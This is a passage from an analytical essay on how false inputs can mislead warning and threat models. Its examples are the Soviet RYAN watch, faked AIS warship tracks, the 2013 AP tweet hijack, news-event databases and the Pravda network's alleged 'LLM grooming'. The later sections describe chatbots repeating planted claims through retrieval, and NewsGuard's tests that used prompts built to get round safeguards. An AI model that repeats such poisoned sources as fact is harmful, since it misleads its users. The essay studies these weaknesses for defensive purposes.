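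Headquarters added to the pressure by sending its own interpretations back to the London residency. It once told officers there that a NATO document calling for better communications in a crisis was a further sign of preparations for a sudden attack. This would have shown them what kind of information Moscow wanted next.

The best-documented examples of this loop come from March 1984, four months after the most dangerous moment of the war scare, and appear to depend heavily on Gordievsky, who was second in command of the London residency. The Board had other sources for general Soviet fears, but censorship makes it hard to tell which of them could confirm the details from the residency. Its account of the loop therefore can't be treated as fully independent of his.

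### How the watch and the model may have been connected

The loop could have alarmed Soviet leaders without a computer. Fischer found no sign in the East German files that the KGB or the HV A had ranked the 292 indicators, given them numerical weights, or set a threshold number of indicators for predicting an attack. It is unknown whether such a threshold existed elsewhere. According to the files, the services tried to process the indicators by computer but had problems with software and method that they apparently never solved.

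This is consistent with the reports of 40,000 weighted elements, because those elements belonged to the model, while the East German files concern the watch and mostly date from 1984 or later. The KGB may never have shown VRYAN to its allies. The model's location is also uncertain. The Advisory Board described a KGB model, while Gordievsky placed a large model of the correlation of forces, with numbers and relative weights, in the Ministry of Defence. They may have been describing the same system or two different ones.

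If officers' reports entered the model as data, a false story in a London newspaper could have affected the score that the Politburo received. The Advisory Board wrote that harmless items from public sources had entered "the data base". But it used the name VRYAN for both the model and the watch, so it may have meant a separate file of officers' reports. Without the list of elements, nobody can say whether blood donation was one of them. A single element would probably have had little effect on the score, because with equal weights each would make up 0.0025 per cent of the total.

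The model may instead have encouraged the KGB to start or expand the watch. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* describes a KGB analysis done with a newly developed computer program in early 1981, months before Andropov's announcement. According to a 1988 US intelligence estimate, VRYAN's results may have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. The timing fits but does not establish that the score caused the watch. Andropov had other reasons for concern, including new American missiles and a US president openly hostile to the Soviet Union.

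Alternatively, the two systems may never have exchanged data but alarmed the same people. A Politburo member might have read in one document that Soviet strength had fallen to 45 and in another that NATO was preparing for war, and taken each as independent confirmation of the other. But both rested on the belief that a stronger United States would be tempted to attack.

### Misleading material from American double agents

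The Soviet services also received material that their opponents had chosen for them. It came through double agents, whom the KGB believed to be its own spies but who worked for the other side. To keep the KGB's trust, the agents' American controllers had to supply documents that seemed worth having. An adversary therefore controlled what entered a feed that the KGB treated as a priority.

The FBI told the Advisory Board that, in some of these operations, US agencies had provided material on current or proposed military programmes and strategies, and that some of it "could be interpreted to imply US capabilities and intentions to initiate a preemptive attack". The documents were not necessarily false. A genuine plan could mislead a reader who did not know how unlikely it was to be carried out, and a controller focused on the agent's credibility might not notice how the material would look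 in Moscow.

There is no evidence that the Americans were trying to influence VRYAN, or that the material reached it. The Board learned about the model from reporting that became available only in the spring of 1987, after the war scare had ended. It did not investigate the deception programmes the United States was running at the time, although it learned enough to recommend a review. The case shows that an adversary controlled a channel carrying material that could have supported a false alarm, but it is not a known case of data poisoning aimed at a model.

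The evidence for deliberate deception of Soviet warning systems is stronger for naval and air operations. Fischer's earlier study for the CIA (1997) describes US-led operations near the Soviet Union that used concealment and deception to defeat Soviet early warning. They were also meant to offset the damage done by John Walker, a spy who had enabled the Soviets to read American naval communications. These operations hid real activity, whereas the double agents' documents may have suggested activity that did not exist. But hiding ships and aircraft could also have increased the fear of attack, because a lack of warnings was less reassuring once the Soviets knew that their systems could miss forces close to their borders.

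The KGB knew that false signs could mislead it. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of its foreign intelligence arm, raised "the problem of not getting deceived" with the East Germans and told them that the indicators needed revision. Markus Wolf, who led the HV A, added that the services should constantly check whether a development was really a crisis.

### How close Able Archer 83 came to war

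From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise used a new message format, and its script moved NATO forces from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at general alert. The Advisory Board also heard that some US aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

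The Soviet response was larger than in previous years. Some air units moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. Commanders put forces on thirty minutes' notice around the clock. They also stopped almost all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. The Board thought this was probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions.

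Gordievsky says that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its residencies in western Europe a telegram reporting that US bases had gone on alert and implying that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. There was no such alert. Jones acknowledges that no text of the telegram is available and that Gordievsky is the only source for it. The Board gives the same uncertain date, so its account may come from him too.

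Other evidence supports the view that the Soviet alarm was real. The History News Network cites, among other items, a public statement in November 1983 by the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, about the difficulty of telling a NATO exercise from an attack. This is ambiguous evidence, because Soviet leaders also wanted to turn western Europeans against new American missiles. A secret letter from the KGB's chairman in September 1984 is harder to dismiss as propaganda. He wrote that the KGB's most important task was not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike.

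Soviet leaders could fear an attack without expecting one imminently. Fischer points out that in 1981, the year he launched the watch, Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. A secret CIA article, released in 2018, describes the KGB's assessment as "more of a storm warning than a hurricane alert". In November 1983, US intelligence detected none of the large-scale mobilisation that many analysts would have expected before a Soviet attack on NATO.

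That last argument is weaker than it appears. The Board found that when US analysts had no information about a Soviet unit's readiness, they assumed the unit had not raised it. The Board also suspected that the Soviets had tried to prepare secretly to avoid provoking the attack they feared. It concluded that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but that it was hard to tell how worried.

The available evidence does not establish that either warning system caused the military response. Soviet preparations began on 20 October and the flights stopped on 4 November, both before the telegram that Gordievsky remembered. Earlier reports from the watch may have contributed to the general anxiety. VRYAN is a less likely trigger for such a short-lived alert because its known inputs included slow-changing figures such as budgets and workforce size. No RYAN report from November 1983 is publicly available.

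American analysts made almost the opposite mistake to the KGB's. In a May 1984 intelligence estimate, they concluded that each unusual Soviet action had a separate military or political purpose, and that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Each explanation might have been reasonable on its own, but together they excluded a common cause. The Board, which wanted analysts to compare several explanations, treated the same actions as a pattern and concluded that the fear had been real. Its conclusion is more persuasive because several actions, such as withdrawing military trucks from the harvest, sacrificed too much to be only for show.

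During the exercise, Leonard Perroots, who handled intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe, knew that Soviet air units had raised their readiness but recommended that American forces not raise theirs. He did more than anyone else to prevent a wider alert, though he may have had little idea of the danger. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If he had advised raising readiness, KGB officers sent to look for an alert at US bases might have found one.

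## False ship positions in vessel-tracking data

Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system designed to prevent collisions, so an analyst can follow much of the world's shipping from a desk. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst working with two environmental groups, found signs that someone had faked the AIS positions of nearly a hundred warships.

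### What AIS takes on trust

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, requires the Automatic Identification System (AIS) on passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. Each AIS message gives the ship's identity, position, speed and course (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026). The position normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver. The identity is a number called the MMSI, which the protocol does not authenticate, according to *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026). A receiving station can check a message's format, but not whether it came from the ship it names. Even a correct position does not show what the ship is carrying, which was the question at issue in a mistaken intelligence report about a Chinese cargo ship in 2026.

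Shore stations and satellites pick up the messages, and companies combine them into feeds that they sell to traders, shipping firms and governments. Some public tracking sites also accept data from volunteers. *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, Bergman's account of his investigation for Global Fishing Watch, describes how organisers of simulated yacht races fed invented boats into one such site, where they appeared beside real traffic. Such sites pass their data on to other providers, so an analyst who checked one against another might have found the same imaginary yacht on both, a form of circular reporting that involves no human source.

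A ship can appear in the wrong place for three reasons. The simplest is that its operator deliberately broadcasts a false position. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence that four tankers did this in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to hide their visits to Russian ports. They could have switched AIS off, but Raymaker and colleagues point out that insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign. The false positions are meant to deceive distant observers, since people at the dock can see the ship.

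The second reason is interference with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the GPS signal and usually leaves a ship without a position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a counterfeit, so the ship's receiver calculates a false position and AIS broadcasts it. The counterfeit signal may also deceive the crew and every other ship in the area.

In the remaining case, someone inserts a track for a ship that is elsewhere and may not be broadcasting, without involving the ship's crew or equipment. This is a plain case of input injection against any model that takes AIS data as input.

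### Two warships that stayed in Odesa

On 18 June 2021 the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen docked in Odesa, Ukraine. That night AIS showed them leaving again. The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?* puts the apparent departure near midnight. The tracks crossed the Black Sea to within two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. Both ships were still in Odesa, about 180 miles away, where live webcams showed them throughout, according to TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*.

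MarineTraffic, a public tracking site, had received the positions from a station at Chornomorsk, near Odesa, and other sites had the same data. If that station also supplied the positions at the end of the voyage, near Sevastopol, its location should have raised suspicion. Bergman says a shore antenna usually has a range of at most about 60 miles. Other estimates are higher, and the weather affects reception, but Sevastopol would still be a long way off.

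GPS interference is an unlikely explanation. The Maritime Executive's *Who Moved the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship* notes that no other vessels seemed to be affected and that ships tied to a pier might not have had their GPS and AIS running. It also considers whether someone imitated AIS signals or the crews entered false data. Bergman's later findings make an inserted track the most likely of these explanations.

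Nobody has established who falsified the positions. An editor's note in RNT Foundation's *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea* (2021) blamed Russia within days. The naval analyst Anders Puck Nielsen told Bateman, in *HMS Defender* (2021), that he suspected a warning to the crews. Both guesses are reasonable, but suspected false tracks from the same month also showed two Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters. A Russian forger might have added those tracks as cover, or the forger might not have been Russian.

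On 23 June Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the waters Russia claims, and Russian forces were responding to its actual presence there. Russia said it fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* treats this encounter and the false track as separate incidents, each with its own logic.

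Less than a week later, tracking sites showed the American destroyer USS Ross five miles off Crimea with a Ukrainian patrol boat. The track caused a stir among people who follow military movements online. A webcam again showed the destroyer in Odesa, and the US Navy confirmed it was there.

### How Bergman found the others

Bergman's search began with a Swedish newspaper report about nine Swedish navy ships that had appeared on AIS, apparently on manoeuvres, on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish navy said the positions were false. At first Bergman could not distinguish them from genuine broadcasts. But AIS messages contain much more than the position and speed that other ships display, and he found a pattern in this extra data that was specific to the false tracks. He then searched a global database for other ships with the same pattern.

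The search covered August 2020 to July 2021 and flagged nearly a hundred naval vessels, from more than a dozen countries according to a radio interview carried by KENW (2021). Satellite images confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven navies. The evidence for the other ships is weaker because it is mostly the shared pattern. Bergman does not describe that pattern in the article, which makes it harder for a forger to remove but also prevents outsiders from repeating the search.

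Wherever Bergman could match a suspect track to a satellite image taken at the same time, the image showed no such ship. He then checked the same ships at times when their AIS looked normal, and each time a vessel appeared at the broadcast position. This makes it unlikely that the satellites were missing warships or that he had the wrong identity numbers. A radar image from September 2020 does not show the USNS Bruce C. Heezen, a 100-metre American survey ship, at its reported position, though two Norwegian trawlers about a third of its length are plainly visible nearby. The false track had the Heezen entering the Baltic on 23 September, but four days later an apparently genuine broadcast placed it off Virginia, too far away to have made the crossing in that time.

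Only shore antennas, not satellites, had received the suspect positions. Some of those antennas were much too far from the ships' reported locations. A station in Gdynia, Poland, for example, reported a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles to the west. But nearby stations reported other false positions, so a distance check alone would have missed some. Bergman at first suspected a single corrupted station, but then found that the tracks came from several. He still did not know how the tracks had entered the data.

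Whoever made the false tracks took care to place most of them near ports and in crowded waters, where real warships tend to use AIS. Together, the confirmed and suspected tracks showed 11 warships from NATO and allied countries entering Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or the disputed waters around Crimea. One was the destroyer USS Roosevelt, which appeared four nautical miles inside Russian waters on 26 November 2020. The apparent incursion was so short that no satellite image coincided with it. Bergman doubted it partly because a real one would probably have provoked a Russian reaction and news coverage. That argument is fair months later, but it would have been little help to someone watching the track live.

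### What an automated watch would make of the track

The navy at Sevastopol would have been hard to fool, because its lookouts could see there was no destroyer two miles away. A distant ministry that relies on AIS is easier to fool. Suppose such a ministry uses a model to estimate the chance that Russian and NATO forces will exchange fire within a day. The model starts at 1 per cent and assigns a likelihood ratio of 8 to a NATO warship approaching Sevastopol at night.

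| What the model counts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Defender's track alone | 7.5% |
| Both ships, allowing for the fact that they travel together | 9% |
| Both ships, as independent evidence | 39% |
| Both ships on two tracking sites, as four independent items | 98% |

The likelihood ratios are invented, including the 1.2 for Evertsen in the second row. In the last row, double counting one forged voyage makes war appear almost certain.

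If the ministry had discovered the forgery and cut the AIS source weight to 0.2, as in the border-sensor example, Defender's real approach on 23 June would have raised the estimate only from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

No public evidence shows that the 2021 tracks changed the output of any threat model or that a government acted on them. Bergman warned that a false track could be used to justify an attack. The only people known to have believed the tracks were online observers, and webcam footage soon showed them that the tracks were false.

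### How long the checks take

At 30 knots, a warship would take five or six hours to sail from Odesa to Sevastopol. An analyst who saw the tracks leave port had time to check a webcam before the tracks reached Sevastopol. Most false tracks will not start within view of a public camera, and the other checks vary greatly in speed. The times below for cameras, coastal radar and ship registers are rough estimates.

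| Check | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera | Minutes | Covers few places, mostly ports |
| Coastal or ship's radar | Minutes | Short range; shows an object but not its name |
| Ship register | Seconds | Useless if the forger borrows a real ship's identity |
| Satellite radar (Sentinel-1) | Up to about two days for the next image over Europe | Misses short incursions; less reliable for ships under 50 metres |
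| Satellite photograph (Sentinel-2) | Usually longer | Needs daylight and clear skies |
| Receiver records | Minutes if the provider stores the station with each position | Some false positions come from plausible stations |

Bergman did not have full records linking positions to antennas, and his investigation took months. Once he found the pattern, a computer could search for it. Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide* describes how he also automated the comparison between AIS and satellite radar. This shortens the analysis, but the analyst still has to wait for the satellite.

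*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* proposes a check that could work while a ship is still broadcasting. Every transmitter has slight physical imperfections, so a shore station that has recorded a ship's radio signature can test whether a new message came from the same equipment. This would help detect another transmitter posing as the ship. It would not expose GPS interference, because the ship's own transmitter sends the false position. It also would not help with a track that someone inserts into the data after the receiver.

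### The Baltic, the Black Sea and the Gulf in 2025 and 2026

Interference with satellite navigation now produces far more false ship positions than have been attributed to fake warship tracks inserted into the data. Raymaker and colleagues looked for this interference in broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software flags a ship when at least 70 per cent of its positions over half an hour look wrong, because they put it on land, show it moving faster than 60 knots or place it more than five kilometres from its predicted path. The software then looks for places where many ships are flagged at once.

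It found 31 zones, and the researchers consider the evidence of spoofing strong in 22 of them. Outside reports support 13 of those 22. The Black Sea was the worst affected, with 902 to 2,297 ships affected, depending on how strict the test was. The median zone included ships from 30 flag states, so the operators probably weren't all colluding to report false positions.

One zone lay in the Red Sea near Port Sudan. In January 2025, false tracks there followed a latitude that matched, to the fifth decimal place, the one the container ship MSC Antonia broadcast before it ran aground in May. The ship was stuck for more than five weeks. An analyst with the January data could have warned that the area was dangerous, although AIS cannot show where the transmitter was or who operated it.

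*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) found similar activity between December 2025 and February 2026. In the Baltic, ships passing the Danish island of Bornholm suddenly appeared in the data near Kaliningrad. In the Black Sea, false positions formed circles around Novorossiysk and Sevastopol, and three days of data were not enough to locate some of the ships. The method also flagged a daily pattern around Amsterdam that probably came from faulty data. The researchers chose a feed with little filtering because some providers remove implausible positions before an analyst can see them.

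The largest disruption came with the war in Iran. The shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships on 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes, according to *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 vessels up to 3 March, so the totals evidently depend on what each firm counts. By November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) was reporting interference with up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz.

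A ship reported at an airport is easy to reject, but other false positions are more plausible. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes ships off the United Arab Emirates that appeared on 10 March to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. A monitoring system that counted vessels approaching the strait could have mistaken these tracks for a sudden surge in traffic. MarineTraffic recognised the tracks as false partly because they disagreed with the ships' reported headings, which normally come from a compass. Armed forces use interference to protect themselves from drones and missiles, and commercial ships are not the target. The interference is deliberate, but any damage to a threat estimate may be accidental, so these cases do not count as data poisoning without evidence that someone meant to corrupt the data.

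The methods used to find interference would be poor at detecting another false track like the Defender's. Raymaker and colleagues exclude anomalies that affect only one ship, and Winkel and colleagues require at least two ships to jump between the same places. Both choices reduce false alarms, but a false track that starts in the ship's real harbour and moves smoothly out to sea need not contain a jump.

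Around 21 November 2026, MarineTraffic showed a nonexistent Iranian supertanker, the *Khat Shekan* ("line breaker" in Persian), heading for the US naval blockade. Early social media posts announced Iran's first attempt to break through. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) says that TankerTrackers, which monitors oil shipments, declared the track false within hours. MarineTraffic reported on 22 November that satellite images showed no matching ship. The tanker also had no earlier voyages and no IMO number, the permanent number that identifies a merchant ship, according to the Greek news site Proto Thema's *Μυστήριο με το ιρανικό τάνκερ που δήθεν έσπασε τον αμερικανικό αποκλεισμό*. Software that checked new ships against a register could have flagged this one immediately, unlike the false Defender, which used a real ship's identity.

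Some analysts thought Iran might be sending a message, but the sender remains unknown. A day after the signal surfaced, President Trump told Fox News that any Iranian ship trying to breach the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". The timing does not show that he had heard of the tanker or that it influenced him. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reported that the signal continued on 23 November, the day after MarineTraffic's warning, and indicated that the nonexistent tanker had passed the blockade. A model that received the positions but not the warning would have recorded a successful breakout.

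## False news in feeds that machines read

News arrives as prose, whereas a false ship position is already a number when it enters a model. Software has to turn the prose into a coded event, a count or a written answer before it can affect a threat estimate. An adversary can exploit this step by taking over a trusted source, where one false sentence may be enough. An adversary without such access can publish so much text that the software repeatedly processes the same claim. Hijackers showed in 2013 how quickly a trusted source can spread a falsehood. A Russian network of websites called Pravda may be relying on volume, though researchers disagree about its purpose and success.

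### Twelve words from the Associated Press

Early in the afternoon of 23 April 2013, hijackers posted a message from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The hijacking followed phishing attempts on AP's corporate network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Phishing tricks people into giving away passwords.

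KQED (2013) puts the false tweet from AP's account at 1:07 p.m. in New York, while Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* puts it at 1:08. Other users reposted it about 4,000 times in less than a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell for two minutes, from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1 per cent. Oil also fell, while gold and the dollar rose. AP quickly announced that its account had been hijacked, and by 1:18 the Dow had recovered all its losses. Reuters estimated that the fall had briefly taken $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, a broader index. This loss was only on paper, except for investors who sold before prices recovered.

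The hijackers controlled only one of AP's channels. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared on the agency's news wire, which other media use as their source. A program that required the story to appear on the wire as well would have ignored the tweet. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* suggests that investors trusted the post because of AP's reputation and its account's "verified" mark. That mark identified the account's owner and could not show that someone else had written the post.

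### How much of the fall was due to software

Less than a year before the hijacking, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, had predicted that hackers would crash a market by combining a fake news story with automated Twitter accounts (Gandel 2013). Trading programs could already read news. Thomson Reuters sold a service that turned articles into code in less than a thousandth of a second. Each investment fund then decided how much weight to give each word, and how much more to give established outlets than blogs. Irene Aldridge, who advised hedge funds on such programs, said that many of them simply counted positive and negative words.

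Rich Brown, who ran the Thomson Reuters unit, thought that neither "explosions" nor "Obama" alone would have triggered any selling, but that adding "White House" made a combination even the slowest computer would detect. Yet his service left Twitter out of its feeds because Twitter was too noisy.

*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) states that trading programs used the post as a signal within seconds. Some experts in Dawn's account thought the programs had reacted to people instead. If traders who read the post stopped buying for even a second, programs that watched prices could have detected the lack of buyers and sold. The false story would then have affected those programs even if they never read it, and removing Twitter from their feeds would not have protected them.

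Joe Fox, who founded an online broker, argued that the selling was too fast for people. But the fall took two minutes, which is long enough for a person to read twelve words and place an order, so its speed does not show whether people or computers were selling. Adam Sussman, a market researcher, said that professional investors would have looked for a second report before selling large amounts, but this describes how careful investors ought to behave and is weak evidence of what they did that afternoon. Some of the experts also had an interest in the answer. Joe Saluzzi, who blamed computers, was an outspoken critic of high-speed trading, and Brown was selling news for computers to read.

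Programs did more than half of all share trading, so they would have done much of the selling in any sudden fall. They may also have driven the rise in US government bonds, which many investors buy when they are frightened. International Business Times quotes a bond trader who told Reuters that automatic trading programs could not distinguish a fictitious story from a true one, and that they immediately bought bonds until prices were back at the day's highs. Software probably made the fall steeper, but these accounts do not show how much of the selling came from programs that read the post, programs that followed prices, or people.

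A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, but nobody had corroborated the claim at the time. The FBI and the US Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* leaves open whether the hijackers meant to move the market. They lied on purpose but may not have intended to affect trading software.

A threat model that read both news and market prices could have made a larger mistake. Suppose it starts with a 0.01 per cent chance that someone is attacking the US government and gives an AP report a likelihood ratio of 50. The report raises the estimate to 0.5 per cent. If the model also gives a ratio of 3 to each of four market movements (shares down, oil down, gold up, dollar up) and treats them as independent, the estimate reaches 29 per cent. All four movements were reactions to the same twelve-word report, so the model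 would be counting one report as five independent pieces of evidence. This would be a form of circular reporting, even without a second news story.

AP and the White House could deny the story at once because people at the White House knew that nothing had exploded. The AP post was up for four minutes, according to a CNBC report cited in ASIS's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013). When hijackers posted a false message from Skype's Twitter account on New Year's Day 2014, Skype took more than two hours to remove it.

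### How articles become counts

Conflict-forecasting systems are less exposed to a single sentence because they usually work with counts of events. Two well-known sources of these counts are the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) and GDELT, a global database of events that software extracts from publicly available news. Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) describes ICEWS as a tool to help US policy analysts predict crises that might require a response.

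In the journal *Science*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) explained how the extraction works. The software takes each sentence separately and identifies a subject, a verb and an object. It then assigns the action to a category from a standard list. If a sentence reports that the US secretary of state complained about Russia's support for Syria's president, the software records that the US government disapproved of the Russian government. A scale can convert the category into a number for how hostile or cooperative the action was. A forecaster can add up the events for each country and week and enter the totals into a statistical model.

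A single sentence often lacks the context needed to code it correctly. An article marking the anniversary of a shelling may add a new shelling to the count. GDELT also matched text against a dictionary of patterns, which can misclassify ordinary language. A report that one football team attacked another's goal might be coded as violence.

Wang and colleagues first tested whether different systems recorded the same protests. Across Latin America, the average correlation between GDELT's counts and those of ICEWS was 0.317, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Each had a correlation of less than 0.23 with a hand-coded record. Agreement improved during large surges, such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014, and when the researchers compared weekly or monthly counts instead of daily ones.

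They then checked whether the protests recorded in GDELT had happened. Of 344,481 protest records with working links, 113,932 remained after they removed duplicates and articles that did not seem to concern a protest at the reported time. Of those, 49.5 per cent referred to actual protests. Overall, only 21 per cent of the working links led to an actual protest. ICEWS did better, with about 80 per cent of its filtered records concerning protests, but it also contained duplicates.

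The study measured honest errors in data up to July 2014, so its percentages are not a guide to either system's later quality. The more lasting problem is that neither system was designed to remove duplicates, and some users treated repeated reports as a sign that an event was important. That inference is reasonable when independent editors decide what to cover, but not when one person controls many of the websites.

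Suppose a defence ministry's model counts hostile events near the northern border and normally finds about 40 a week. A forger invents a skirmish and publishes the story on thirty websites, which raises the count to 70. If hostile events are independent, chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in a thousand years. The ministry might attribute the rise to a change in its sources, since Wang and colleagues found that GDELT's growing list of sources made sudden rises hard to interpret. Even then, it could mistake the forger's thirty new websites for an ordinary expansion of coverage.

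GDELT 2.0, which began in 2015, partly addresses this problem. According to the GDELT Project, it keeps a separate table of every mention of an event, with a confidence rating for each. The ministry could therefore count a skirmish with thirty mentions once, but it would still count all thirty if it used mentions to measure importance. The forger could also vary the story, reporting a clash at one village on Monday and another at the next village on Tuesday, so that it became two events. Even perfect removal of duplicates would leave one false event in the database.

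An official reading a forecast may not know which method its designers chose. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues extracted data on protests in six European countries from GDELT. They argue that such data pass through a long series of processing steps, many of them partly or wholly invisible.

Copies have the most effect where genuine news is scarce. Thirty copies of a false story would make little difference among reports of protests in Brazil, but they could outnumber everything published in a week about a remote border district. David Lazer, who worked on the *Science* study, told Northeastern University that these databases omit events that no newspaper or similar outlet reports. A database may therefore contain thirty copies of a false account of a skirmish and no true account of it.

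### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the Pravda network in February 2024 and named it Portal Kombat. Most of the information below about its size comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By March 2025 it had about 150 sites in dozens of languages, aimed at 49 countries. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and write no original articles. Viginum traced them to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

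Few people seem to read the network's sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested that the network was publishing for machines. It called this "LLM grooming", the mass production of text in the hope that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it.

NewsGuard's figure of 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project. Its researchers found that a sample of the network's sites together published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, and they scaled this up to a year. They thought the estimate was probably too low because the sample left out some of the most active sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model, cites both organisations for the figure, although NewsGuard took it from the American Sunlight Project. NewsGuard reported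 6.3 million articles for 2025.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Perplexity, on fifteen false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts for each claim: a neutral question about whether the claim was true ("innocent"), a request for details worded as if the claim were true ("leading"), and an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards ("malign"). Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it and 18.22 per cent did neither.

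One prompt asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. He had not banned it, and the platform had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and one cited three Pravda articles as sources.

The links in the answers suggest a smaller role for Pravda than the headline figure does. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim. Only 56 of the 450 linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those refuted it, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cited sources, so a few of the 95 might still have relied on the network. Others could have come from the state media and influencers that Pravda copies. NewsGuard also stated that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but in its test the chatbots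 cited 92 articles.

### Why another test found 5 per cent

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put thirteen questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They asked in English from Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, cited Pravda sites, and the chatbot used the links to support a false claim in only four of these.

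The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had refuted | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's test | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Detailed claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have hardly covered. When someone asks a chatbot whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, its search returns plenty of good journalism, but a question about whether the Pentagon supervises thirteen biological weapons laboratories in Armenia may turn up little except the false story. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda in response to all types of question.

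The two tests conflict less than their percentages appear to. The academic test asked thirteen neutral yes-or-no questions, whereas two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or were written to elicit a falsehood. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. A fairer comparison would use only NewsGuard's innocent prompts, but the published totals combine all three styles.

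NewsGuard's report may have changed the later results. It was published in March 2025 and explained why several of the claims were false, so by April a chatbot searching for those claims could find the refutation. A commentary from UTS (2025), an Australian university, describes an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts. In that retest, ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

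The chatbots behind the academic averages differed widely. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, and those 28 made up more than a quarter of all its answers. Gemini produced about two-thirds of the answers supporting false claims but never cited Pravda. Its errors may have come from other websites, its training or invention, and there is no way to tell which from the test.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also work together. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target gaps in coverage but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover the same subjects. A network that copies everything will still fill some gaps by chance. Lawfare makes a similar point about false stories that spread through fringe sites until chatbots pick them up. Whether the publisher targeted a gap or filled it by chance makes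 little difference to a user who receives the false answer.

Neither test measured whether Pravda's articles affected what the models learned in training. A link to a Pravda page is evidence that a chatbot found the page while searching, so the documented effect is closer to retrieval poisoning. Detecting training poisoning would require a different test, such as questioning the models with search off or training them on known amounts of false text.

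### Retests since then

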